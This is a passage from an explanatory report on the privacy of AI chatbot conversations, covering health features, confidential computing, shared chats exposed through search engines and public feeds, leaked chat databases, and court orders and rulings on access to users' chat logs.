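Most health conversations do not involve a connected record. In Zaman and Hoque's study, about a fifth of the donated ChatGPT conversations contained health details that users had typed in. Under OpenAI's January terms, moving such a conversation into Health would have kept it out of training and advertising. Since November, conversations that use a connected record have been subject to the same training setting as any others.

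Connecting a record still has one privacy advantage over uploading it, because OpenAI may train on an uploaded file but promises not to train on a connected record. That advantage matters if the woman wants to discuss years of test results. If she has a question about one result, typing it into a temporary chat discloses much less, and she can leave out her name and the hospital's. However, ChatGPT would not have her earlier tests to compare it with.

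OpenAI's release notes also describe "locked chats", introduced on 20 October, which stay hidden until the user enters a PIN or unlocks them with their device. The lock can keep a relative who borrows the phone from reading these chats, but it doesn't hide them from OpenAI, which still stores them in the user's account.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes a stronger version of the separate health space, called Sealed Mode. The provider would not train on conversations in this mode or use them for ads. It would keep them for a short, fixed period and never select them at random for human review. If the user agreed, the chatbot could remember conditions, medications and allergies in a health profile that it used only in this mode. A temporary chat cannot offer this continuity because it is meant to be forgotten.

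Staff would get access only when a particular task required it, and the system would record each access in a log that nobody could alter. Independent reviewers would check the log. Automated systems could still look for serious dangers, such as an imminent threat of suicide, and pass a conversation to a person under defined rules. The chatbot would refuse or redirect requests unrelated to health, to stop people from using the mode to hide abuse.

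ChatGPT Health had some of these features in January, including separate memory and a ban on training and ads. But OpenAI did not promise to exclude health chats from routine human review or let outsiders verify its controls. Its later changes show why Christakis wants "constraint-based privacy", meaning technical and organisational limits instead of policy promises. A system that prevents access takes longer to change than a policy, and outsiders are more likely to notice the change.

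OpenAI's 70% figure is a problem for Sealed Mode, because if people won't move to a separate space for their health questions, the protections won't cover most of what they disclose. Restricting the mode to health would make this worse, since people's problems often overlap. The letter to Calderbrook Freight concerns an illness, a job and a mortgage, so a strict system might reject it as an employment matter. Providers could instead let users seal any conversation with one click, though this would make it harder to prevent the abuse the restriction is meant to stop.

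Even with a well-designed Sealed Mode, the provider would process the conversation, and authorised staff could read it in exceptional cases. A health profile would also be a valuable target for hackers, since it would list someone's conditions and medications in one place. Christakis discusses certification and technical standards as ways to check providers' claims but does not choose between them.

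### Confidential computing

OpenAI encrypts all chats in transit and in storage, and adds further encryption for connected health data. This helps protect the data if someone intercepts a message or steals a disk. But the server must decrypt a message before the model can process it. Researchers have developed ways to compute on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for large AI models.

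*Confidential computing* protects the message during this step. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that even the server's operating system cannot read. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that an administrator could otherwise use to watch the program. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype for private chats from a Stanford group. In a system of this kind, a message would go through four steps:

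1. The user's device creates a new key for the session and exchanges information with the protected area. Both can then calculate a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot.
2. The server's hardware produces a signed measurement of the software in the protected area. The device checks that this matches the software it expects, a process called *attestation*.
3. The device encrypts the message with the shared secret and sends it.
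4. The protected area decrypts the message and passes it through an encrypted channel to a protected chip that runs the model. The answer returns to the user in encrypted form.

Large companies already use this approach. Christakis points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, which does not store users' data after processing it and lets independent experts verify its software. In 2025 Meta launched Private Processing, which applies AI features to WhatsApp messages without giving WhatsApp access to them. OpenAI does not claim on its Health pages that its staff are technically unable to read connected records.

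Attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved software copied every conversation to a log, the measurement would still match. Someone has to inspect the code, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that users be able to check where their data goes. Few people could do this themselves, so most would depend on outside experts and an app that performed the check correctly. Users also have to trust the hardware, because an attacker who obtained the key that signs the measurements could make a malicious server look genuine.

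The protection also ends when the data leaves the protected area. It would not stop someone from reading the chat on the woman's unlocked phone, or cover details she allowed ChatGPT to send to another app. The provider might still know when and how often she used the service.

The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that the provider could not obtain a user's queries from such a system, and that no one could obtain them by subpoena. That may be true if the system erases each message after answering it, but a chatbot with a history and memory has to store messages somewhere. If the provider holds the keys to that storage, it can still read them. If only the user's devices hold the keys, the provider can't read the messages, but a user who loses every device and has no backup of the key also loses the conversations.

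## Private conversations that became public

In the summer of 2025, people found thousands of ChatGPT and Grok conversations through Google, and Meta's AI app showed users' personal questions in a public feed. The users had all pressed a share button, though many apparently did not expect a large audience. Other conversations that users never shared have become public because a company left its database open.

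### Who can read a shared chat

Suppose the woman who wrote to Calderbrook Freight wants her sister to check the letter's tone. She could email the letter to her sister alone. If she creates a share link instead, the chatbot company publishes a copy of the chat at its own web address. A stranger can't guess the address, but the page has no password, so anyone who gets the link can read it.

A link can also reveal more than the letter. Anthropic explained in *Share and unshare chats* that the shared copy of a Claude chat includes every message sent before the user shared it. Her sister would therefore see the original request, including the sentence about the mortgage.

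| Where the chat appears | Who can read it | How a stranger could come across it |
|---|---|---|
| An email to one person | The recipient | The recipient passes it on |
| A page with an unlisted link | Anyone who has the link | Someone forwards or posts the link |
| A public feed | Anyone who opens the feed | By browsing |
| Search results | Anyone who uses the search engine | By searching for words in the chat |

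For her, a search listing would be the most dangerous, because a manager who searched for the firm's name might find her diagnosis.

### ChatGPT's "discoverable" box

On 26 April 2025, OpenAI told users on its help page that search engines did not add shared links to their results. Two days later, it told them there that they could choose to allow this, according to archived versions of the page quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*.

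Willison (2025) reproduces ChatGPT's sharing window in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*. The window was titled "Public link created". It showed a short confirmation, then an unticked checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the line "Allows it to be shown in web searches" under the label. The link and a "Copy link" button came next, followed by icons for posting the link to LinkedIn, Reddit and X. Users could copy the link without ticking the box.

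At the end of July, a reporter searched Google for the part of the web address common to all shared ChatGPT links and found nearly 4,500 conversations. Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* described the search and warned that the count was probably incomplete. Later counts were much higher. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed nearly 50,000 conversations from Google's index, and 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that a researcher had collected almost twice that number. None of these figures shows how many people misunderstood the sharing option, since some users presumably wanted readers.

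Most of the chats were harmless, but Fast Company found people discussing addiction, physical abuse and serious mental illness. One user, who reported having post-traumatic stress disorder, described their sex life, family history and unhappiness in a foreign country. ChatGPT did not display users' names, but some people had identified themselves in the text. Work-related chats included confidential contracts, and TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* mentions a company's internal evaluations of job applicants.

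Mollaeefar and colleagues probably undercounted private details in their study of shared chats, most of them from ChatGPT. In a check of 200 chats, their model missed 31% of those in which human reviewers found private data. The model also did not examine uploaded files, which the reviewers found included CVs and medical prescriptions. In some chats, the chatbot's answer contained a private detail from an earlier conversation. Someone who checked only their own messages before sharing a chat could therefore still publish an illness they had mentioned months before.

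### What removal could not undo

OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July 2025 and began working with search engines to remove the listed chats. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

By then, other people and organisations had copies. Digital Digging found 110,000 complete ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They stayed readable there after the original links stopped working. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said that OpenAI had not asked for their removal and that the archive would probably agree if it did. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* later reported a larger total across several chatbots.

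Some of these people may never have ticked the box, because the archive can save a shared page even if search engines don't list it. *The Washington Post* analysed 47,000 of the archived ChatGPT conversations, according to Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data*. The earliest dated from June 2024, about ten months before OpenAI introduced the box.

Removing a page from Google also doesn't remove it from other search engines' results, as MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* points out. Users can't recall copies that other people have saved, although Mollaeefar and colleagues promised to delete the chats they collected after publishing their study. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that anyone who continues a shared chat gets a separate conversation in their own account,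 which remains there after the original user deletes the link.

OpenAI now says it does not intend search engines to list shared pages. Links from personal accounts still work for anyone who has them, and users can't set an expiry date. If the woman sent her sister a link, it would keep working until the woman deleted the link, the chat or her account.

### Meta AI's public feed

Meta's AI app had a "Discover" page where people could scroll through other users' conversations with the chatbot. 404 Media found embarrassing and personal chats there among the many AI-generated pictures. According to DIGIT, Meta said chats were private by default and appeared on the page only if users chose to share them.

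A user first had to press "share". In Willison's screenshot from August 2025, the app then offered two choices. "Post to feed" would share the conversation "so anyone can see it and engage", while "Share a link" was for sending it to "specific people". Willison considers this wording clear but notes that Meta might have changed it recently, so the screenshot is weak evidence of what people saw in June, when the first complaints appeared.

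Fast Company describes a woman's spoken question about folic acid, in which she gave her age and said she was past menopause. MediaPost's *Meta AI Personal Chats Appearing In Public Search Feed* describes other posts about shame over a disability, precise medical problems and private travel plans. It also quotes Justine Moore, a technology investor who browsed the feed and concluded that many older users had "no idea" their chats were public.

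Moore guessed this from the posts without asking the people who wrote them. The guess is plausible, because someone with a question about a vitamin gains nothing by telling strangers about her menopause. But some people discuss their health openly online, and readers can't tell from the feed alone who meant to post publicly.

The feed was on the app's opening screen, so people could come across a stranger's medical question without using a search engine.

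### Grok and Claude links in search results

Forbes (2025) reported in August that when Grok users pressed "share", xAI created a link and also made the page available to search engines, without a warning. Google estimated that it had indexed more than 370,000 of these pages. This is far more than anyone found for ChatGPT, probably because sharing on Grok took only one step, with no separate box for search listings. Fortune (2025) found medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password among the chats. It noted that some people might have used the button just to email a conversation to themselves.

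Claude's shared chats appeared in search results in 2025 and again in July 2026. TechSpot reported that hundreds appeared the second time, some containing CVs and health details. Anthropic told users that "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat, but did not clearly warn them that search engines might list it.

People also found documents and small apps that users had made with Claude and published through a separate link. Futurism (2026) saw what appeared to be a real patient's medical report, clinical trial results with patients' names, and employee reviews.

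Anthropic replied that search engines could find a link only after somebody had posted it somewhere they could see, such as a forum. But during the 2025 incident, a Claude user told Forbes (2025) that they had never posted their work-related chat online. Both accounts could be true, since the person who received the link might have posted it.

Anthropic's settings may have contributed to Claude chats appearing in Google's search results. A website can block search engines from opening a page, or it can include an instruction on the page not to list it. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found that Anthropic was doing both on 27 July 2026. A search engine that obeys the block never reads the instruction on the page, so it can still list the page if it finds the address on another website. Anyone who clicks on the listing can then read the chat.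 Search Engine Journal could not establish whether the settings were the same when Google first found the links.

Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* that the Claude chats soon disappeared from Google, but many of the links still worked. Users had to unshare each chat themselves and separately unpublish any document made in it.

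### Databases left open

Even users who never share a conversation depend on the security of every company that stores it. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. According to Fortune (2025), it took "minutes" to find, and anyone who opened it had full control of the database and could read users' chat histories.

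BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records* reports that the database held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. Many were technical records, so the total is not a count of conversations. The date doesn't show when the database became accessible. Nobody has publicly shown that an intruder copied the chats, though anyone who looked could probably have found them as easily as Wiz did.

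A larger exposure involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An independent researcher who goes by Harry could read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). The app's makers had set up its database incorrectly, so outsiders could easily get the same access as a logged-in user, Fox News reports. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that some messages asked for suicide notes.

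At least one outsider, Harry, read a sample of the messages. It is unclear how long they were exposed or whether anyone else copied them. The leak came from the app's own copy of the conversations, though users who chose Claude or ChatGPT within the app may have thought Anthropic or OpenAI was protecting them.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million exposed files belonging to 302.ai, another service that provides access to AI models. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Some of the logs were customer-support conversations, and those customers may never have heard of 302.ai. Business documents were also exposed, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026). Cybernews did not confirm any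 malicious access.

Software faults can also send a message to the wrong place. *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* describes ChatGPT prompts that appeared in a Google tool for website owners in 2025, although the users had not shared them. Investigators traced the prompts to a faulty prompt box that apparently sent users' text to Google as search queries.

### Whether users had agreed

OpenAI first told the press that shared chats appear in Google only if users "explicitly select" the box that makes them discoverable, Macao News reports. This is a better defence than Anthropic had for its 2025 request to train on chats. ChatGPT's box was unticked by default, so users could not make a chat discoverable by ignoring it, whereas Anthropic's switch was already on.

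Ticking a box shows agreement only if the person understands what it does. Willison points out that users had to know that a link could be public yet hard to find, that "web searches" meant Google and not ChatGPT's own search feature, and that ChatGPT could control what Google listed. People also click through windows quickly to finish what they are doing. Willison adds that so few people would want a private chat on Google that a sensible user might assume the box meant something else. A user might have thought, for instance, that a friend could open the link only if the chat was "discoverable".

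When OpenAI withdrew the option, it conceded that people could share things by accident, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier reply. It did not say what share of people had ticked the box, a figure that would help to show how many did so by mistake. One in three would suggest widespread confusion, whereas if only one in a thousand ticked it, most of them may have wanted others to read their chats.

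Meta could also say that its users had taken two steps, and by August the wording was clear. xAI had the weakest case, because Grok users had agreed to create a link but saw no notice on the screen that search engines would receive it too.

Anthropic was right that anyone with a Claude link could read the chat, but most people would take "anyone with the link" to mean the people they send it to. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) likewise concludes that the danger arises when users treat a public link "as a private handoff". Anthropic knew about this danger from the 2025 incident and could have mentioned search engines on the screen before it happened again.

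The companies' reply does not cover other people whose details appear in a shared chat. The patients named in the trial results and the employees in the reviews had not pressed a share button. A hospital or employer may have broken its duties by publishing their details, but that doesn't mean those people agreed to it.

### What a clearer prompt would state

Users need to know who will be able to read the chat, how much of it those readers will see, and whether deleting the link will remove every copy. A prompt for the woman's letter could read:

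> Anyone will be able to find this chat on Google. They will see all 12 messages, including your first one, which mentions an illness, your employer and missed mortgage payments. Other websites may keep copies after you delete it.

Below this, she could choose between "Only people I invite", "Anyone with the link" and "Everyone, including search engines", with the first selected by default. If the chat would appear under her name or picture, the prompt should show her that too.

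The prompt shown before sharing should name the personal details in a chat, because people seldom reread a long chat before sharing it. One exposed ChatGPT conversation was 116,024 words long, according to Information Security Buzz. OpenAI now warns users on its help page not to share health or financial details. Mollaeefar and colleagues would have chatbots scan a conversation before the user shares it, and the security site SafetyDetectives suggests removing personal details automatically. Either method would miss some details, as the researchers' own model did, so the prompt should not suggest that the rest of the conversation is safe to publish.

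Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked Meta to show clearer text when people share a chat and to use the phone's usual sharing menu, which people already know. In *Meta* (2025), Mozilla also asked the company to notify everyone who had already posted a chat and tell them how to delete it. Such a notice would cost little to send and would help people who had misread the screen.

Better wording still can't help people who don't read it, so the default matters more. Anthropic has since made inviting particular people by email the normal way to share a Claude chat, according to its *Share a chat with specific people*. Those invited can read the chat but can't copy it into their own accounts. Links to shared Duck.ai chats expire after 30 days, according to DuckDuckGo's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*. The woman's sister could still take a screenshot under either system, but a forgotten link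 would be much less likely to lead a stranger to the letter.

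## Court access to stored and deleted conversations

A court can order a chatbot company to keep conversations that users have deleted, or to give stored ones to the opposing side in a lawsuit. Both happened in the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times, later joined by other news publishers, alleges that OpenAI copied millions of its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. To prove the second claim, the publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had written to its users, who had no part in the dispute.

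### The order to keep deleted chats

In a US lawsuit, each side must preserve evidence and give the other side relevant material, a process called *discovery*. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, left discovery disputes to a magistrate judge, Ona Wang. In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was still deleting ChatGPT conversations. Wang refused to make the company keep every conversation, but asked whether it could set aside the ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this would go against users' wishes and privacy laws in many countries.

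By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep those chats without a court order. On 13 May, Wang's (2025) order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* directed the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs (records of conversations) that it would otherwise delete. This applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted conversations would add little to the tens of billions it already held and that keeping them disregarded users' privacy. Wang refused on 16 May, repeating an example from January in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, then hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. In that case, the remaining conversations would understate the copying.

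Wang cited no evidence that such users deleted chats more often than anyone else. Most people who delete chats probably have other reasons, such as hiding an illness from a relative. But nobody could check for a difference once OpenAI had erased the chats. That was a good reason to keep some of them, but less of a reason to keep them all, since a random sample would have been enough for the comparison. Wang did invite both sides to propose limits.

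### Which users the order covered

OpenAI explained the order to users on 5 June, 23 days after Wang issued it, in a post titled *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). According to the post, the order affected users on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero data retention agreement, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. OpenAI stored the chats separately, and only a small legal and security team could open them. Someone who deleted a chat about an illness on 20 May, expecting the usual erasure within 30 days, did so before OpenAI explained in this post that it would keep the chat.

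Claims Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI asked Stein on 3 June to cancel the order, but it stayed in force through the summer. Some users tried to join the case to protect their data. According to TechRound, Wang ruled that they were not parties to the lawsuit and could not object.

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving data from selected accounts linked to website domains the publishers had flagged.

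On 22 October OpenAI told users that it was still storing "limited historical" data from April to September 2025, but gave no date for destroying it. The period probably starts in April because chats users deleted in the second half of that month were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived. An American who deleted a chat that summer therefore can't assume that it is gone, though a German has more reason to believe that it is.

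| Order | Conversations | Accounts | Who may read them | When OpenAI told users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep deleted chats (13 May 2025) | Those OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, until 26 September 2025 | Free, Plus, Pro, Team and most API accounts | A small OpenAI legal and security team | 5 June 2025 |
| Hand over a sample (7 November 2025) | 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024 | Consumer accounts | The publishers' outside lawyers and consultants | 12 November 2025 |
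| Hand over older sets (9 March 2026) | 88 million from before OpenAI added a filter against copied text | Not specified | The publishers' side, under a protocol to be agreed | No entry in OpenAI's account of the case as of November 2026 |

### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample came from stored consumer chats and ended in November 2024, so it did not include the deleted chats that OpenAI had set aside in 2025.

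The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers could see. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations connected with the publishers' work. On 7 November Wang ordered the company to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details, citing a California case in which music publishers had received five million records of Claude conversations. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered those records, so the court there had not had to rule on an objection about users' privacy.

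OpenAI told users about the order five days later, in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The post explained the dates, the types of account and who would have access, but not how users could find out whether the sample included their chats. OpenAI accused the Times of demanding "your private ChatGPT conversations", which was a fair description of the material but also an attempt to win support in the lawsuit.

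On 3 December, Wang refused to reconsider, treating every conversation in the sample as relevant, including those with no newspaper text. OpenAI's main defence is *fair use*, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and the company bases it partly on the many things people do with ChatGPT besides reading news. A letter about medical leave could therefore count as evidence, as an example of a use unrelated to the Times.

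In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that a request must be proportionate to the needs of the case as well as relevant. The publishers' estimates implied that 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations (0.001% to 0.006%) would be specifically relevant to their claims. OpenAI proposed finding these by searching for keywords and for short runs of words that matched the articles. Software could label the remaining conversations by type, and the publishers would receive only the labels.

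This proposal would have exposed far fewer people, and labels are probably enough to show what share of users want help with letters. But the publishers would have depended on their opponent's search. A search for runs of words can miss a close paraphrase, and the publishers could not have checked what it missed without seeing more of the sample. A neutral expert could have run the search and read a few thousand of the conversations it rejected to see what it had missed.

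Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three reasons Wang considered the burden on users small. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted how the publishers could use it. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered To Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the restrictions included an "attorneys' eyes only" label. The sample's relative size does not protect the people whose chats are in it, but the protective order is a substantial safeguard, because a lawyer who leaked a chat would risk punishment by the court.

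Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, in which an appeals court protected people who were not parties. Stein found ChatGPT users' privacy interests weaker, because they had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. Stein also found no rule that a court must choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Stein had to decide only whether Wang's rulings were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", phrases that ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes from the decision.

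"Voluntarily" overstates how much choice many users had. They did choose to type their messages, unlike people whose phones the police have tapped, but they could not use ChatGPT without sending their words to OpenAI, and DuckDuckGo's survey suggests that most people did not know a court could obtain their messages.

OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. The Times had refused to hand over its own employees' chats with OpenAI's models, partly to protect journalists' sources, and Wang had declined to make the newspaper do so. The comparison has some merit because both sets contain private material that does not identify anyone. But the law gives journalists some protection for their sources and has no similar rule for people who tell a chatbot about their health.

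### What remains after names are removed

OpenAI told Stein that its process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but is not designed to remove medical or financial details. Even if it also removed the employer and the date from the woman's letter, this would be left:

> Please help me write to HR at [COMPANY] asking for eight weeks' medical leave from [DATE]. I've just been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis and I start treatment next month. Don't make it sound as if I'm leaving. I've missed two mortgage payments and I can't lose this job.

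A lawyer in New York who read this would not know who wrote it, but someone in HR at Calderbrook Freight who had recently approved eight weeks' leave for an employee with multiple sclerosis would recognise her and also learn about the mortgage. The rest of the conversation could make her easier to identify, for example if she later asked ChatGPT to mention her job title and her depot.

OpenAI cited AOL's 2006 release of searches by about 650,000 people. AOL had removed their names, but two Times reporters identified one woman from what she had searched for. That release was more dangerous because anyone could download it and it grouped each person's searches together. The ChatGPT sample includes perhaps one stored conversation in a thousand, so most people in it probably have only one or two. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, argues that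 such a large collection makes it "exponentially easier" to connect details across chats. This would be a serious danger with complete histories, but the argument is less convincing for a random sample with so few chats per person. The greater risk is that a single chat contains enough to identify someone.

OpenAI's argument also counts against its own practices. Its promise to erase deleted conversations does not cover chats it has already de-identified and separated from an account. If removing names does not keep a diagnosis or a debt private when the Times' lawyers have the text, the same is true when OpenAI has it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

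Heavier redaction can hide more personal details, but it also removes evidence. When OpenAI handed over the sample in December 2025, its software had made about 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work with fewer redactions, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. OpenAI produced a new version a week later. The publishers complain that some of their names and web addresses are still missing from it, which makes it harder to find their articles. The first version presumably protected users better, but it also protected OpenAI by hiding more of the evidence.

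### Another 88 million conversations

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the publishers on how to protect users' privacy. *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the order. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles. They may therefore show more copying than later logs.

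According to a motion the publishers filed in July (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI had assembled the sets for Project Giraffe, an internal study of how often ChatGPT repeats copyrighted text. It had gathered the 78 million conversations by June 2023 and removed personal details from them. OpenAI therefore still had research copies of three-year-old chats. Users who had deleted the originals in the meantime had probably not removed these copies.

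OpenAI had opposed handing over the larger set, partly on privacy grounds. But in May 2026 it told the publishers that the set had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer where they could inspect OpenAI's training data. The publishers say this was a mistake or concealment. Either way, OpenAI had already given them access to tens of millions of users' conversations while telling the public that it was fighting to keep 20 million private.

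OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running account of the case, covers the order for 20 million conversations and OpenAI's compliance. As of November 2026, it had no entry for the other 88 million, so a user who relied on it would greatly underestimate how many conversations the court had ordered OpenAI to hand over.

### Whether OpenAI kept the deleted chats

In the July motion, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying evidence. They allege that the company deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and continued after Wang's order of May 2025. They also say it wrongly told the court that it could not search its logs. They say OpenAI had to replace about 10% of the 20 million conversations they had chosen as a sample, about half because it had deleted the originals and the rest because of what it called a processing error.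 They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions.

OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade the privacy of people uninvolved in the case (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In its formal reply in August, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

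The motion is one side's argument, and much of the testimony it relies on is blacked out in the public version. The publishers say an OpenAI witness admitted that the company took no steps to comply with the order. Yet in May 2025 Wang thanked OpenAI for having begun to comply, and OpenAI told users in June that it was storing the chats. The missing originals are stronger evidence because they suggest that OpenAI deleted more than a million conversations from a sample the two sides had agreed on. If users had asked for those deletions, OpenAI may have disobeyed the court by doing what it had promised them.

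People who deleted chats in the summer of 2025 therefore can't be sure whether OpenAI kept them. If the publishers are right, OpenAI erased some chats that it had told users it was keeping.

### When a user's own chats are the evidence

The publishers were not interested in who the users were, but in a criminal case or a dispute with an employer, the other side wants a particular person's chats, identified by name.

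Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, the former chief executive of a financial services company, with fraud. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on the case. FBI agents found them when they searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). The government did not need to ask Anthropic for the documents, so they could have reached court even if Anthropic had stored nothing.

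Heppner's lawyers argued that two rules protected the documents. *Attorney-client privilege* keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice out of evidence. The *work product* rule protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* reports that the lawyers compared the chats to notes a client makes before a meeting. Heppner had passed the chats on to the lawyers.

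Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Heppner in February 2026. Claude is not a lawyer, so a conversation with it is not between client and lawyer. Rakoff also held that the work product rule did not apply, because the defence lawyers had not told Heppner to use Claude.

Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to keep users' messages and Claude's answers, train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Rakoff relied on those terms to conclude that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality in the chats, according to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026). The court treated users as having consented to the policy, without asking whether Heppner had read it.

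This part of the ruling is the harshest for ordinary users because Rakoff used a document meant to inform them as a reason to deny one of them protection. Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case-Strategy Communications with Gen-AI Tool Not Privileged* points out that he did not consider that Claude users can opt out of training. Opting out might not have helped, since Anthropic could still disclose chats to the authorities. But email companies also hand over messages when the law requires it, and people do not normally lose the privilege by emailing their lawyers. Rakoff's first reason, that Claude is not a lawyer, is therefore more persuasive than the one based on the policy.

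Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the *Heppner* ruling is flawed and could deprive people of legal help. They ask whether a defendant who talked to a lawyer through an AI translator would also lose attorney-client privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision, arguing that a chatbot takes part in a conversation instead of just recording a person's thoughts.

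### A ruling the other way

In the same month, a federal court in Michigan protected material that a person without a lawyer had prepared with ChatGPT in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* describes the two results as opposites.

The rulings are easier to reconcile than they appear. People who represent themselves do the work a lawyer would otherwise do, so the work product rule clearly serves a purpose for them. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. Work product protection is also harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because showing a document to an outsider does not usually end the protection unless an opponent is likely to get the document. The courts still seem to disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot is more like using a word processor or telling another person.

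According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the questions *Heppner* left open include whether the result would change if a lawyer had told the client to use the chatbot, if the service were not open to the public, or if the provider had a different privacy policy. Someone facing a lawsuit should therefore ask a lawyer before discussing the case with a consumer chatbot.

Neither ruling would help the woman who wrote to Calderbrook Freight much, because she wanted help with a letter to HR rather than legal advice and was not yet preparing for a lawsuit. In a lawsuit over her dismissal, a judge would decide whether the chat was relevant. She might be able to black out the sentence about the mortgage. But if she claimed that losing the job had caused her money problems, the firm could use that sentence to show that the problems had started earlier.

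### Government requests

Governments also ask providers directly for users' data. OpenAI requires a search warrant or an equivalent order before it gives US authorities the content of chats. It reported receiving 71 government requests for user information or content in the second half of 2024, and it disclosed information from 132 accounts. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the end of that year, so fewer than one in a million were affected. The number has probably risen as more people use ChatGPT and more investigators think of requesting its data.

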